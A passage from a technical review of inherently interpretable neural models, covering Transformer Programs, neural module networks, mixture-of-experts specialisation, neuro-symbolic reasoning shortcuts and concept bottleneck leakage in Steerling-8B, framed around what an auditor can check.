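At position 5 the token is "c", so the matching head attends to the earlier position where the copying head stored "c". That is position 2, where the token is 3. The letters at positions 1 and 3 are new, so nothing matches and the head attends to the start token instead, which the classifier can turn into "unknown". Researchers had already found this combination of copying and matching, known as an induction head, in ordinary transformers.

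The copying head's rule pairs position 9 with position 0, as noted earlier, and also pairs position 0 with position 7. An auditor can work out from the code whether these pairings matter. The heads in this model can attend only to earlier positions, so position 0 cannot reach position 7 and falls back on the start token. Position 9 does store the wrong token, but the matching head never reads it because that head searches only earlier positions and position 9 is the last. The classifier could still use the wrong token, and the auditor would have to check the weights to rule this out.

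### What the sorting program contains

Friedman and colleagues next trained programs for the seven tasks that Weiss and colleagues had used to demonstrate RASP. The inputs had at most 16 tokens for the two bracket tasks and 8 for the others. The table gives the accuracy of the best program for each task and its length before and after automatic removal of unnecessary code.

| Task | Example | Accuracy (%) | Lines | Lines after pruning |
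|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the input | abbc → cbba | 99.79 | 1,893 | 713 |
| Histogram: how often each token occurs | abbc → 1221 | 100.0 | 324 | 160 |
| Double histogram: how many different tokens occur equally often | abbc → 2112 | 98.40 | 1,309 | 423 |
| Sort | cbab → abbc | 99.83 | 1,503 | 635 |
| Most frequent: different tokens in order of frequency | abbc → bac | 75.69 | 1,880 | 666 |
| Balanced brackets, one kind |()) → valid only after the 2nd and 4th bracket | 99.30 | 9,975 | 892 |
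| Balanced brackets, two kinds | ({})({}) → valid after the 4th and 8th bracket | 99.09 | 5,406 | 733 |

Per-token accuracy exceeds 99 percent on five of the seven tasks. If errors were independent, 99.83 percent on sorting would mean that about 98.6 percent of eight-token sequences were sorted entirely correctly. A person could write a perfect program in the same format for many of these tasks, so the errors come mostly from the difficulty of training.

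To see how a learned program sorts, Friedman and colleagues examined a smaller model with two layers of four heads, which was also over 99 percent accurate. Its code has about 300 lines, excluding the classifier's weights. The RASP program sorts by counting smaller numbers, but the learned code doesn't follow that method or any other recognisable sorting algorithm.

The program contains many rules tied to particular positions and tokens. When filling position 1 or 2, one head in the first layer selects a 1 if the input has one, and the classifier then raises the score for answering "1". For positions 3 to 6, the same head looks for a 4, and the classifier raises the score for "4" if it finds one. Answering "1" early is a reasonable guess because low numbers usually end up near the front, but it is wrong for an input with three 0s and a single 1, where the 1 belongs in fourth place, so other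 heads have to correct the scores. Friedman and colleagues also found two heads in successive layers that together carry a token from an early position to later ones, and from a late position to earlier ones. They found this pair by stepping through the code in an ordinary Python debugger.

The constraints may partly explain this style of program. The RASP method needs the test "is smaller than", which matches one number to several others, but each row of a predicate matrix allows only one match. When Friedman and colleagues allowed several matches per row, accuracy was similar but the heads were harder to understand. A restriction that makes each head easy to read can therefore rule out the simplest overall algorithm, leaving the model to approximate it with many small rules.

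The double histogram program also relies on guesses. One head counts how often the current token occurs, and an MLP layer reduces the count to two cases, "at most once" and "more than once". In the second case the classifier favours the answers 1 and 2, because when a token occurs several times in an input of at most eight tokens, few others are likely to occur equally often. Every step is visible in the code, but the rule relies on what is true of typical inputs and does not compute the answer.

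### Exact conversion and understanding

Any setting of the gates, predicate matrices and MLP layers gives a valid program, so even an untrained Transformer Program would convert exactly into code, though the code would do nothing useful. The format makes the conversion exact, so the builder can guarantee it before training starts. Whether a person can understand the code depends on what the model learns in training.

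An auditor who doesn't understand a program can still answer some questions from its format alone, such as whether any head in a loan model reads the postcode. A short script can list what every head reads. Friedman and colleagues found that, across their programs for the RASP tasks, 79 percent of the ordinary (non-counting) heads in the first layer used position as the query and 83 percent used it as the key. In later layers, more of the heads took the outputs of earlier parts as values.

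This advantage is weaker for text, which does not come with ready-made variables. To label names in news articles, Friedman and colleagues limited the vocabulary to the 10,000 most common words and described each word by a few variables with 32 possible values each. Training determined which words share a value. The best program scored 76.1 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false labels, against 66.2 for a baseline that gives each word its most common label.

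In this program, one value of the variable "Var3" covers "Australia", "France", "Spain" and "England", which is easy to interpret. Another covers "TORONTO", "BALTIMORE" and "BOSTON", but also "Akram", a surname. A third includes "at" and "In", along with "Saturday" and "match". One head copies the preceding word's Var3 value, and if it is this third value, the classifier raises the score for a place name. The code describes this rule completely, but a reader who summed it up as "a preposition comes before a place" would overlook "Saturday" and "match", which have the same effect through this head.

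If a bank's model read applications as free text, the postcode would therefore have no variable of its own. The model would represent each postcode as a combination of values, some of them shared with other words, and rare postcodes would all become the same "unknown" token. An auditor could still trace every path from those values to the decision. But nearly every path would also carry information about other words, so finding one would reveal little about whether postcodes affect the decision.

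Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that learned programs can be complicated and unintuitive. They suggest reading a large one as a collection of features that a person can interpret separately, rather than as a single algorithm. This gives a weaker understanding than people have of a sorting routine they wrote themselves. To predict the output of twenty voting rules, a reader has to add up the votes, whereas knowing that a sorting routine counts smaller numbers is enough to predict its output on any input.

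### Adaptive Transformer Programs

Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025), in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, tried to make the programs shorter and more accurate by changing the training method, the ordinary attention heads and the counting heads.

The softmax formula never gives an option a weight of exactly zero. During training, Lai-Dang and colleagues gradually replace it with sparsemax, which divides the scores by the temperature and finds the closest list of non-negative weights that sum to one. This often sets some weights to zero. For two options with scores of 1.0 and 0.5 at a temperature of 0.5, softmax gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27, while sparsemax gives 1 and 0. The model therefore spreads its weight over many options early in training and over only a few later.

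In the attention heads, they add a second attention pattern next to the one from the predicate matrix. This pattern has a graded score for every pair of query and key. The head blends the two:

A = g × A(predicate) + (1 − g) × A(score)

A small neural network sets g, a number between 0 and 1, according to how far the predicate's pattern departs from a reference pattern. The aim is for the model to rely on the graded scores when the rule seems uncertain. Finally, the counting heads receive positional information along with the numbers they add up, so their outputs no longer have to be whole numbers.

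Lai-Dang and colleagues reran the original method for comparison:

| Task | Accuracy, original (%) | Accuracy, adaptive (%) | Lines, original | Lines, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and numbers | 100.0 | 100.0 | 107 | 101 |
| Reverse | 99.74 | 99.99 | 859 | 779 |
| Histogram | 99.94 | 99.95 | 199 | 189 |
| Double histogram | 66.78 | 91.81 | 586 | 513 |
| Sort | 99.98 | 99.86 | 945 | 895 |
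| Most frequent | 76.44 | 80.80 | 1,334 | 894 |
| Brackets, one kind | 99.69 | 99.93 | 1,297 | 1,086 |
| Brackets, two kinds | 97.98 | 98.14 | 1,316 | 1,065 |

The largest gain, on the double histogram, is doubtful. Friedman and colleagues had reported 98.40 percent accuracy for the original method, above the adaptive version's 91.81 percent. Menon and Beloglazov reran the original method in *Modular Counts, Smarter Programs* and got 99.88 percent. Lai-Dang and colleagues list 10,000 training examples where Friedman and colleagues used 16,000, which may explain part of the difference. Results for these models also seem to depend heavily on details. When Menon and Beloglazov gave the model running counts of each token as an extra input, accuracy on a larger version of the task rose from 50.89 to 98.14 percent. But when they combined these counts with another counting module, accuracy on the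 small version fell to 82.17 percent.

The reduction in length is more consistent. On the most-frequent task, every combination of the three changes that Lai-Dang and colleagues tried produced a shorter program than the original, although the new training method alone lowered accuracy to 73.61 percent. The largest reduction was in sorting questions by type, where the program shrank from 5,520 lines to 827 and accuracy fell only from 84.2 to 83.6 percent.

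Lai-Dang and colleagues treat shorter programs as easier to interpret, and print two versions of a double histogram head as an example. The original head has a separate rule for most positions. The adaptive head groups them, so that positions 0, 3 and 4 attend to position 7, and positions 1, 2 and 5 attend to position 6. The adaptive version is shorter and faster to read, but a reader can still not know what its rule is for. The answer in this task depends only on how often tokens occur, not on where they are, so it isn't clear why any of these positions should attend to 6 or 7.

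The changes may also mean that the printed programs no longer match the networks exactly. Friedman and colleagues had considered graded scores and more flexible numbers, and warned that graded scores would make programs longer and that more flexible numbers might make it impossible to turn MLP layers into tables. Lai-Dang and colleagues write that they extract programs much as before, and that the main difference is in how a person interprets them. The attention rules they print include predicates but omit the graded scores and the blending weight g. If g ends up between 0 and 1 in a trained model, those rules leave out part of what the head does. An auditor would want to compare the outputs of the code and the network on the same inputs before relying on the code.

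### The Discrete Transformer

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) give up exact conversion to get formulas that people can recognise. Their model, the Discrete Transformer, keeps the separate variables and the gates, but each variable is now a single number that can take any value. Attention heads only move numbers between positions. The MLP layers consist of small independent networks, each normally reading two numbers and writing one. The output is a weighted sum of all the variables. As in the adaptive version, training starts with blended choices and ends with firm ones.

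A variable that can take any value has no finite table, so Zhang and colleagues have to infer what each part of the model does from its behaviour. For attention heads they use hypothesis testing: they run the model on validation data, record where each head attends, and compare the record with two patterns. A "fixed offset" head attends to the position a fixed number of steps back. A "windowed extremum" head attends to the largest or smallest of the last few values. If the match is close enough, they convert the pattern into a line of code.

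For the small networks, Zhang and colleagues use symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of inputs and outputs. Their program, PySR, starts with simple expressions, then combines and alters them over many generations, favouring those that are accurate and short. The search is manageable because each network usually has only two inputs. They then work backwards from the output, dropping variables whose weight in the final sum is close to zero and replacing each remaining variable with its formula until only the original inputs are left.

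One model learned to compare the last two digits of a sequence of 0s and 1s, with the answer 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Let x be the current digit and p the previous one. The extracted code contains two heads that both copy p, and one small network with the formula

v = 3.57 × (p − 0.41) × (x − 0.41) − 0.61

The output is −0.56v + 0.17x + 0.10p + 0.07p, where the last two terms come from the two copying heads. Nobody would recognise the task from this. But after multiplying out, the output is approximately

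0.99x + 0.99p − 2.00xp + 0.01

which is x + p − 2xp up to small errors. This formula gives 0 for two equal digits and 1 for two different ones. Software for algebra does the simplification automatically. A person can then verify the result in four lines, one for each pair of digits.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 24 tasks with whole-number answers, mostly from earlier work on recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time. The extracted programs scored 1.00 on 20 of them after rounding, including addition modulo 3 and several simple physics problems. The clear failures were division by 3, at 0.67, and a problem about motion in a magnetic field, at 0.02. The method also recovered formulas for five tasks with continuous values, such as a moving average, with typical errors below 0.01.

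These programs approximate the network and can hide exceptions. The copying head in the letter-and-number program attends to the previous position everywhere except at the start and at position 9. A hypothesis test that requires only agreement at most positions could label it "fixed offset 1", and the exception would disappear from the code. In that model the exception happens to be harmless, but an auditor reading the simplified code would not know there was anything to check. The extracted code is reconstructed after training, although the network's design makes this much easier.

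The tests also find only patterns that someone has listed. The matching head in the letter-and-number program fits neither of the two standard patterns, since it selects a position by comparing tokens. Zhang and colleagues had to add a new pattern for such heads before they could extract a program that looks up a value by its key. In their main experiments, some heads matched no pattern, but these did not affect the result. One of these heads attended in a disordered way, and tracing the connections showed that no other part of the model used its output. The gates made this easy to establish without knowing what the head computed.

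Larger models tend to produce longer code for the same task, because several parts learn to do the same thing. A model with four layers, each containing four heads and four small networks, produced a 78-line program for adding two numbers. A penalty on the weights of the final sum reduced the program to 22 lines with almost no loss of accuracy.

The design of the model also affects which algorithm it learns. To find the larger of two successive numbers, the model normally computes p + max(0, x − p). When Zhang and colleagues removed the small networks, it learned to attend to the larger number and copy it. In a task based on the motion of a spring, it normally computes each output from the two before it:

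yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ

With those two outputs hidden, the model learned yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁, which follows from applying the first formula twice. Both formulas fit the training data equally well, so tests on similar data could not show which one a model uses, but the extracted code shows it.

All of these models are very small. The Discrete Transformer's sequences had ten elements, and Zhang and colleagues expect that tasks combining information from many positions may need more layers for longer inputs. A version whose small networks each read two numbers failed to learn to tell whether the last three digits contain an odd number of 1s, but succeeded when each network could read three. Lai-Dang and colleagues note that their programs can classify and label text but cannot write it.

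## Modular networks, and whether a module does what its name says

Transformer Programs stay small partly because every part has to reduce to something printable, such as a lookup table. Modular networks drop that requirement. Each module has a named job and stated inputs and outputs, but is an ordinary neural network inside. An auditor can see which modules ran and what they passed to each other, but until someone tests a module, its name is the only indication of what it does.

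### A network assembled for each question

*Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) presents a network that answers questions about pictures. A parser, software that works out a sentence's grammar, turns each question into a short program that determines which modules run and how they connect.

Most modules exchange heatmaps, which are grids of numbers with high values at the relevant places in the picture. An "attend" module makes a heatmap from the picture, "re-attend" changes a heatmap, and "combine" merges two. At the end, either "measure" turns a heatmap into an answer such as "yes" or a number, or "classify" uses the heatmap and the picture to name a property such as a colour. A follow-up, *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering* (2016), renames "attend" to "find", and later work kept that name.

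The question "Is there a red shape above a circle?" becomes this program:

```
measure[is](combine[and](attend[red],
                         re-attend[above](attend[circle])))
```

Suppose the picture has four cells, with a red square at top left, a green triangle at top right, a blue circle at bottom left and a red triangle at bottom right. If every module did what its name suggests, the outputs would be:

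| Module | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| attend[red] | The picture | High at top left and bottom right |
| attend[circle] | The picture | High at bottom left |
| re-attend[above] | The circle heatmap | High at top left |
| combine[and] | The red heatmap and the shifted one | High at top left |
| measure[is] | The combined heatmap | "Yes" |

Training adjusts all the modules together using only pictures, questions and final answers, so attend[red] is never shown where the red shapes are. Andreas and colleagues call the names "a notational convenience" and point out that a module labelled "cat" starts out no better at detecting cats than couches. Reuse pushes modules to specialise. The same attend[red] appears in the programs for many questions, so if it highlighted circles instead, many of the answers would be wrong.

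On 244 questions about simple coloured shapes, the network was right 90.6 percent of the time, against 65.3 percent for a conventional network. It did almost as well on six-module programs after training only on shorter ones, which suggests that the modules had learned functions that carry over to new combinations. Andreas and colleagues also inspected some of the heatmaps, which looked as expected, but did not score them.

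On photographs, the modules alone answered 42.7 percent of questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 54.8 percent when Andreas and colleagues combined the modules' answers with those of a second network that reads only the question. That network can answer "brown" to "What colour is the bear?" without any information from the picture. It is a side channel of the kind described earlier, because the program lists one step that finds the bear and another that names its colour, but the answer may come from neither.

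The program can also be wrong. The parser reduced "Are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" to be(people, likely). *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (2017) reports that on another set of questions the parser often failed and fell back on a generic layout that did not reflect the question's structure. An auditor can catch such errors by reading the program, but can't catch a module that does the wrong job this way, because the program looks the same.

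### Scoring what the modules produce

Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, checked the modules' intermediate outputs systematically. One of their examples is the sentence "All the dogs are black", which becomes

```
equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))
```

For a picture in which one of the dogs was not black, the network correctly answered "false", but find[dogs] missed a dog, though a person reading the program would expect it to return every dog. Subramanian and colleagues attribute this to find doing some of the filtering meant for filter.

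They built one network for NLVR2, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence correctly describes a pair of photographs, and another for DROP, a set of questions about text passages that often require counting, sorting or arithmetic. When scoring the modules, they supplied the correct programs so that parser errors could not lower the scores.

In the picture network, an object detector proposes boxes around possible objects, and each module gives every box a probability. For 536 examples, annotators drew the boxes that each module should select. A module's choice counted as correct if the overlap between its box and an annotated box covered more than half of their combined area. Subramanian and colleagues computed F1 for the selected boxes. Even perfect modules could have reached only 0.89, because the detector sometimes proposed no suitable box.

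| Version of the picture network | Answers correct (%) | F1 of module outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional model without modules | 71.7 | – |
| Flexible count module | 71.2 | 0.11 |
| Count module that adds up probabilities | 68.4 | 0.28 |
| Count module that also corrects for overlapping boxes | 69.6 | 0.28 |
| The same, with words isolated from their context | 67.3 | 0.33 |
| The same, with find and filter pre-trained instead | 69.6 | 0.36 |
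| The same, with both changes | 68.7 | 0.47 |

The most accurate modular version had the least faithful modules. Its count module received the boxes' visual features as well as their probabilities, so it could locate objects by itself. In one example, the find module gave meaningless probabilities to most boxes, and the count module still produced the correct answer, three. A count module that only adds up probabilities cannot compensate for such errors. If the find module misses a dog, the total is wrong, and training corrects the find module. Simple addition can also miscount, since twenty boxes with a probability of 5 percent each would add up to one object. The version that corrects for overlaps also learns to ignore such low probabilities, using fewer than 300 parameters.

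Isolating words is meant to keep information about the rest of the sentence out of a module's input. Modern language networks represent each word together with its context, so in "red car" the vector for "car" may already contain "red". A find module that receives this vector can select only red cars, in which case filter[red] has no effect. In a sentence about llamas eating, find[llamas] selected no llamas, presumably because the vector for "llamas" also contained "eating" and none of the llamas in the picture were eating. The module did select the llamas when the other words were blanked out.

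Pre-training supervises the intermediate step directly. Subramanian and colleagues trained the find and filter modules to select the right boxes, using questions such as "Are there any red cars?" from another dataset with labelled objects. Together with the isolated words and the restricted count module, pre-training raised F1 from 0.11 to 0.47 and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

An F1 of 0.47 is still far from 0.89. Some of the gap comes from strict scoring of boxes that were slightly out of place. Under a more lenient rule, the least and most faithful versions scored 0.25 and 0.62. The rest of the gap varies with the object. The find module averaged 0.71 for dogs, which are common in the data, but 0.22 for rolls of toilet paper and 0.05 for safety pins. An auditor who confirmed that it works for dogs would therefore know little about what it does with a rarer word.

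In the text network, each module spreads a total probability of 1 over the words of the passage. Annotators marked the phrases each module should select for 215 questions. The score is

score = −Σ log(probability on phrase i), summed over the correct phrases

and lower is better. With one correct phrase, a module that puts half its probability there scores 0.69, and one that puts 1 percent there scores 4.6.

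Subramanian and colleagues gave this network example programs for 4,000 training questions. It still averaged 11.2 (lower is better), so training on the right programs did not make the modules carry them out. They then also trained the modules that pick out numbers and dates, using labels that simple rules had extracted from the text. The average improved to 6.5. Modules without labels of their own improved too, with the general find module going from 13.7 to 7.6. The F1 score for answers was 65.7, compared with 65.3 before.

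Without modules for sorting and comparing, the average module score worsened to 8.4, because the "find" module then had to select the longest touchdown by itself, although it was meant to select all of them. Subramanian and colleagues also trained versions without example programs. In these, removing "extract-answer", a module that goes straight from the passage to the answer, improved the module score from 9.5 to 6.9 but lowered answer F1 from 63.5 to 60.8.

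The results were mixed on whether faithful modules cope better with new kinds of questions, which would give builders a reason to want them. On the picture task, the least faithful network tended to generalise best. On the text task, Subramanian and colleagues trained on questions about maximums and "greater than" and tested on minimums and "less than", and supervising the modules raised F1 from 32.3 to 78.3.

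### When training assigns the jobs

Neural module networks at least say which module should handle which step. Many modular designs leave this to training as well, through a router that learns which modules to use for each input. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested whether such modules end up with separate jobs. They generated data from known rules, so they knew what the right division of labour was. In the simplest version, each example contains two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a label c that says which rule applies:

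y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂

Each rule has its own α and β. The network has as many modules as there are rules, and its output is a weighted sum of theirs,

ŷ = Σ pₘ ŷₘ

where the router sets the weights pₘ. Ideally, each rule would get a module of its own.

They trained about 20,000 models with between 2 and 32 rules. Many showed what Mittal and colleagues call collapse, in which some modules do little or nothing and others cover several rules. In one model with four modules, one never ran and another handled two rules. They measure collapse as

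C = R/(R − 1) × Σ max(0, 1/R − p(m))

where R is the number of modules and p(m) is the share of the work that module m does. The shares in this example are 1/4, 1/4, 0 and 1/2, so C = 4/3 × 1/4 = 1/3. C is 0 if all modules do equal work and 1 if a single module does everything.

Modules can share the work equally without specializing. A router that assigns inputs at random has no collapse, but every module then handles a bit of every rule. Mittal and colleagues therefore also measured how close each model came to having one module per rule. Learned routing did better than random assignment but fell well short of the ideal, and the gap grew with the number of rules. The gap remained even when the router received only the label c, with no irrelevant information. Training on final answers usually did not find the correct assignment, although it would have improved performance. Models with routers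 fixed to that assignment performed best in 61.4 percent of experiments, compared with 7.3 percent for models with ordinary learned routing.

A builder might respond by cutting the connections between modules, so that each has to do its own work. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tried this with two modules of 25 neurons, each given a picture of one handwritten digit. The task depended on both digits and on whether their sum was odd or even. Each module could do its part by recognising its own digit and receiving one bit from the other module, indicating whether the other digit was odd or even.

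They varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that were present. A standard measure of structural separation is then

Q = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p)

which is 0 for full connection and 0.5 for complete separation. To measure specialisation, they trained a separate classifier to read each digit from each module's internal state. A specialised module would reveal its own digit and not the other. They also switched modules off, and compared a module's states while holding one digit fixed, with similar results.

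Networks with Q above 0.4, a level considered highly modular, were only weakly specialised. Specialisation rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. At Q = 0.4, about 69 of the 625 possible connections in each direction remain, far more than are needed to send a single bit, and the trained modules shared more information than necessary. Small modules and separate inputs favoured specialisation. Correlation between the two digits reduced it, because a module that recognises one digit then also has much of the information about the other.

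These are tiny networks on an artificial task, and the exact threshold will differ elsewhere. But applicants' incomes, postcodes and races are correlated too, so we have little reason to expect an "income" module in a loan model to carry information only about income.

### Expert modules in language models

Many of the largest language models already contain modules. In a mixture-of-experts model, several smaller networks called experts replace the MLP layer, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Developers adopted the design to save computing power, and nobody gives the experts names before training. Researchers disagree about what, if anything, each expert specialises in.

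*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) compared the neurons of experts with those of ordinary MLP layers in 12 models. It tested how well a single neuron could detect each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a type of code. Expert neurons did better, and their advantage was larger in models that use a smaller fraction of their experts at a time. The comparison somewhat favours the experts because it used the best result from any expert in any layer, which gives a model with many experts more chances to contain a good detector.

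A language model then wrote a one-sentence description of each of several hundred experts, based on the 20 passages where the expert had the most effect. A second language model used each description to distinguish passages where that expert was active from passages where other experts were. Most descriptions had F1 scores above 0.8. The experts had narrow jobs, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, or responding to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran.

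Such a description is incomplete for an audit because it summarises the passages in which the expert was most active and gives little information about what the expert does the rest of the time. An expert described as closing brackets might also respond weakly to postcodes, and this procedure would not reveal it. Herbst and colleagues recommend treating the descriptions as tentative and checking them by switching experts off.

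Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, give a reason for this caution. They ranked neurons in six models by how much each contributes to text from a given field, such as medicine, mathematics or code, and kept the top 6.25 percent. Two samples of text from the same field shared 58 to 74 percent of these neurons, while samples from different fields shared 15 to 24 percent. So the models have specialised neurons. But although the router switches each expert on or off as a whole, the neurons for one field are spread over many experts, and most experts serve several fields. The experts richest in neurons for a field received a share of the routing that was only 4 to 26 percentage points higher for that field's text than for other text.

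Some researchers have designed expert layers to be more readable. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) describes image-classification layers that can hold very large numbers of experts. With 32 experts, one handled alligators, limousines and a quilt. As the number rose to 1,024, experts increasingly specialized in a single class of image, which the paper measured by removing each expert and recording which classes lost accuracy. Herbst and colleagues cite several language models built with a similar aim, including Monet, whose designers describe its experts as monosemantic, meaning that each has a single meaning. More experts with narrower functions should be easier to describe. However, someone still has to work out each description after training, so the names come from post-hoc interpretability even when the modules are part of the network's design.

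### Correct rules with the wrong concepts

A builder can remove much of the uncertainty by writing part of the model as explicit rules. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) studies neuro-symbolic models in which a neural network recognises concepts in the input and rules written by people connect those concepts to the answer. Even then, a model can fit the training answers as well as possible with concepts that do not mean what their labels say. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut.

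Suppose a network reads handwritten digits from 0 to 3, and a fixed rule adds two of them. The training data contain only the pairs of pictures in the first three rows below, each labeled with its sum but not with the individual digits. One network reads every digit correctly, and another reads each 1 as 2 and each 2 as 1.

| Digits in the pictures | True sum | Correct reader | Reader that swaps 1 and 2 |
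|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| 3 and 3 | 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| 1 and 1 (not in training) | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 |

The addition rule is correct in both networks, and both get every training answer right, so longer training on the same pairs would not correct the swapped reader.

Marconato and colleagues showed how to count such solutions by going through every possible relabelling of the digits and keeping those that leave all training answers correct. Here the readings of 0 and 3 are fixed, because 0 + 0 must be 0 and 3 + 3 must be 6. The readings of 1 and 2 only have to add up to 3, so they can be (1, 2), (2, 1), (0, 3) or (3, 0). Only (1, 2) is right, and the other three are shortcuts. Adding the pair 1 and 1 to the training data would eliminate all three. Training the network to give the product as well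 as the sum would rule out (0, 3) and (3, 0) but not (2, 1), because 1 × 2 = 2 × 1. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts in general to symmetries of this kind in the rules.

Complete data is not always enough either. Marconato and colleagues trained models on every possible pair of digits from 0 to 9. When one network read both pictures together, it could misread a digit in some pairs and not in others, and between 83 and 100 percent of the accurate models had learned shortcuts, depending on the method. When one network read each picture separately, none had. But this fix failed when training covered only 16 of the 100 pairs, and one method scored 99.3 percent on sums but 0.2 percent on digits.

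Shortcuts also occur in more realistic tasks. Marconato and colleagues trained a model on real driving scenes to recognise 21 concepts, such as a clear road, and use them to decide whether the car should move forward, stop or turn. The method guarantees that the model's decisions obey the written safety rules. The model's F1 score was 71.4 percent for the actions but only 39.4 percent for the concepts. It could therefore correctly be certified as always obeying its rules, even though it would often be applying them to a wrong description of the road.

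A bank could have the same problem. Suppose its written rule refuses a loan if income is too low or if the property is overvalued. A network that confuses the two conditions makes the same decisions as one that doesn't, because either condition leads to refusal. But it gives applicants the wrong reason, so they may spend months raising their income when the problem was the house. If the bank later reuses the income detector to set credit limits, those limits will be wrong. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) says that accuracy on final answers cannot distinguish correct concepts from faulty ones, and *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) shows that, in general, final answers alone do not determine the right concepts.

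Training on labels for the concepts themselves can help modules learn the concepts they are named for. In the driving model, adding these labels raised concept F1 from 39.4 to 60.5 percent, while action F1 fell from 71.4 to 68.2 percent. But with the 16 pairs of digits, concept labels alone helped one of three methods a little and the others hardly at all. Two methods learned the digits well only when Marconato and colleagues also penalised the model for neglecting some of them. In the driving data, many labels for the concepts behind left turns were wrong, and the model's concepts for left turns stayed wrong too.

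A modular structure therefore does not guarantee that each module does what its name says. Builders can make modules match their names more closely by supervising the intermediate steps and by withholding from later modules the information they would need to do an earlier module's job. To check whether this has worked, an auditor has to measure each module on the kinds of input the model will receive in use. That requires correct intermediate answers, which someone has to produce by hand, as the annotators did when they drew boxes around the dogs.

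## Partial structure in language models: concept layers and sparse weights

A general language model has no short list of modules whose outputs people could check by hand, so builders who want to keep its abilities have to accept less structure. Guide Labs, a company that builds readable models, tied one layer near the output of a language model to tens of thousands of named concepts and left the layers below it unconstrained. Researchers at OpenAI removed almost all the connections in a network so that a person could follow the ones that remained. They did not name any concepts in advance.

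### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020. One function, φ, turns the input x into scores for a list of concepts that people have labelled, and a second function, ψ, predicts the answer y from those scores alone:

c = φ(x), y = ψ(c)

Training penalises wrong concepts as well as wrong answers. In the original design, ψ is a weighted sum, so anyone can calculate how much each concept contributed to an answer.

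Suppose a loan model has two concepts, "stable income" and "low debt", each with a score between 0 and 1. It approves an application when

4 × stable income + 2 × low debt − 4.5

is above zero. Two applicants with identical finances live in different places:

| Applicant | Stable income | Low debt | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode A | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.10 | Approve |
| Postcode B | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.90 | Refuse |

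Both applicants have a stable income and both income scores are above 0.5, so a test of whether the model recognises stable incomes would find no error. But the score also depends on the postcode, and this dependence decides the outcome. Researchers call it leakage when a concept score carries information not described by its label. Training encourages leakage whenever the extra information helps to predict the answer.

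Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, point out that leakage does not change the arithmetic. Raising the income score by 0.1 still raises the total by 0.4, exactly as the weights indicate. The problem is that the label describes only part of what the score contains. Their example is a variable labelled "sports" that also encodes gender.

Koh and colleagues countered leakage by training φ separately and training ψ on the true labels. Since those labels are the same for both applicants, ψ cannot learn to use the difference between 0.95 and 0.70. After training, ψ receives φ's scores and may still respond to that difference, but training did not reward φ for encoding the postcode in it.

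A fixed list of concepts also leaves out information. This is tolerable when a model only chooses between "approve" and "refuse", but a model that writes text needs far more information than any list covers. In 2024 Ismail and colleagues adapted the design to models that generate data by adding a second, unlabelled set of variables for everything the named concepts miss. They trained the two sets to hold different information. The more information passes through this unlabelled side channel, the less an auditor learns from the named concepts.

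### How Steerling-8B splits a prediction

Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, has a concept layer of this kind. Madsen and colleagues first built the list of concepts. An existing language model tagged 44 million short passages with about 14 million different tags. Software grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded the incoherent ones, and a language model named the rest. After merging near-duplicates and adding short lists for tone, demographic references and alignment-related topics, Madsen and colleagues had 33,732 labels. They then trained a smaller model to label the training text.

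The main part of Steerling-8B is a transformer that learns by restoring hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. At each position it produces a vector h. A standard model would multiply h by an output matrix to get a score for every possible token. Steerling-8B first splits the vector into three:

h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, is a sum of vectors for the named concepts, each multiplied by an activation between 0 and 1. The second, u, is the same kind of sum over roughly 100,000 unnamed concepts, which the model works out for itself during training. The remainder, ε, is whatever these two leave over. In the finished model at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts can be active at a position. The output step is linear, so the score for a token y splits in the same way:

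score(y) = k·W(y) + u·W(y) + ε·W(y)

where W(y) is the row of output weights for that token. If the score for "denied" is 6.0, an auditor can therefore find that, say, "missed payments" contributed 1.6 and "high debt" 0.9.

The three parts always add up to h exactly, because the remainder is defined as h minus the other two. This would hold even if the named vectors were random, so whether the parts mean anything depends on training. Madsen and colleagues reward the model for activating the concepts that the labels list, and for making u match what the correct named concepts would leave over. They penalise linear dependence between k and u so that the two do not duplicate each other. They also drop the remainder at random during training, which discourages the model from relying on it.

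To reduce leakage, they use a gradual version of Koh and colleagues' method. Early in training, the output step always receives the vectors for the true labels. Later it receives the model's own activations half the time, and by the end of the second training stage it receives only those activations, as it must when the model is in use. Training still rewards activations that match the labels at that point, but the output step can also learn from any extra information the activations carry.

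The labels themselves are loose. Each one applies to a whole passage, so the model computes the probability that a concept occurs somewhere in it:

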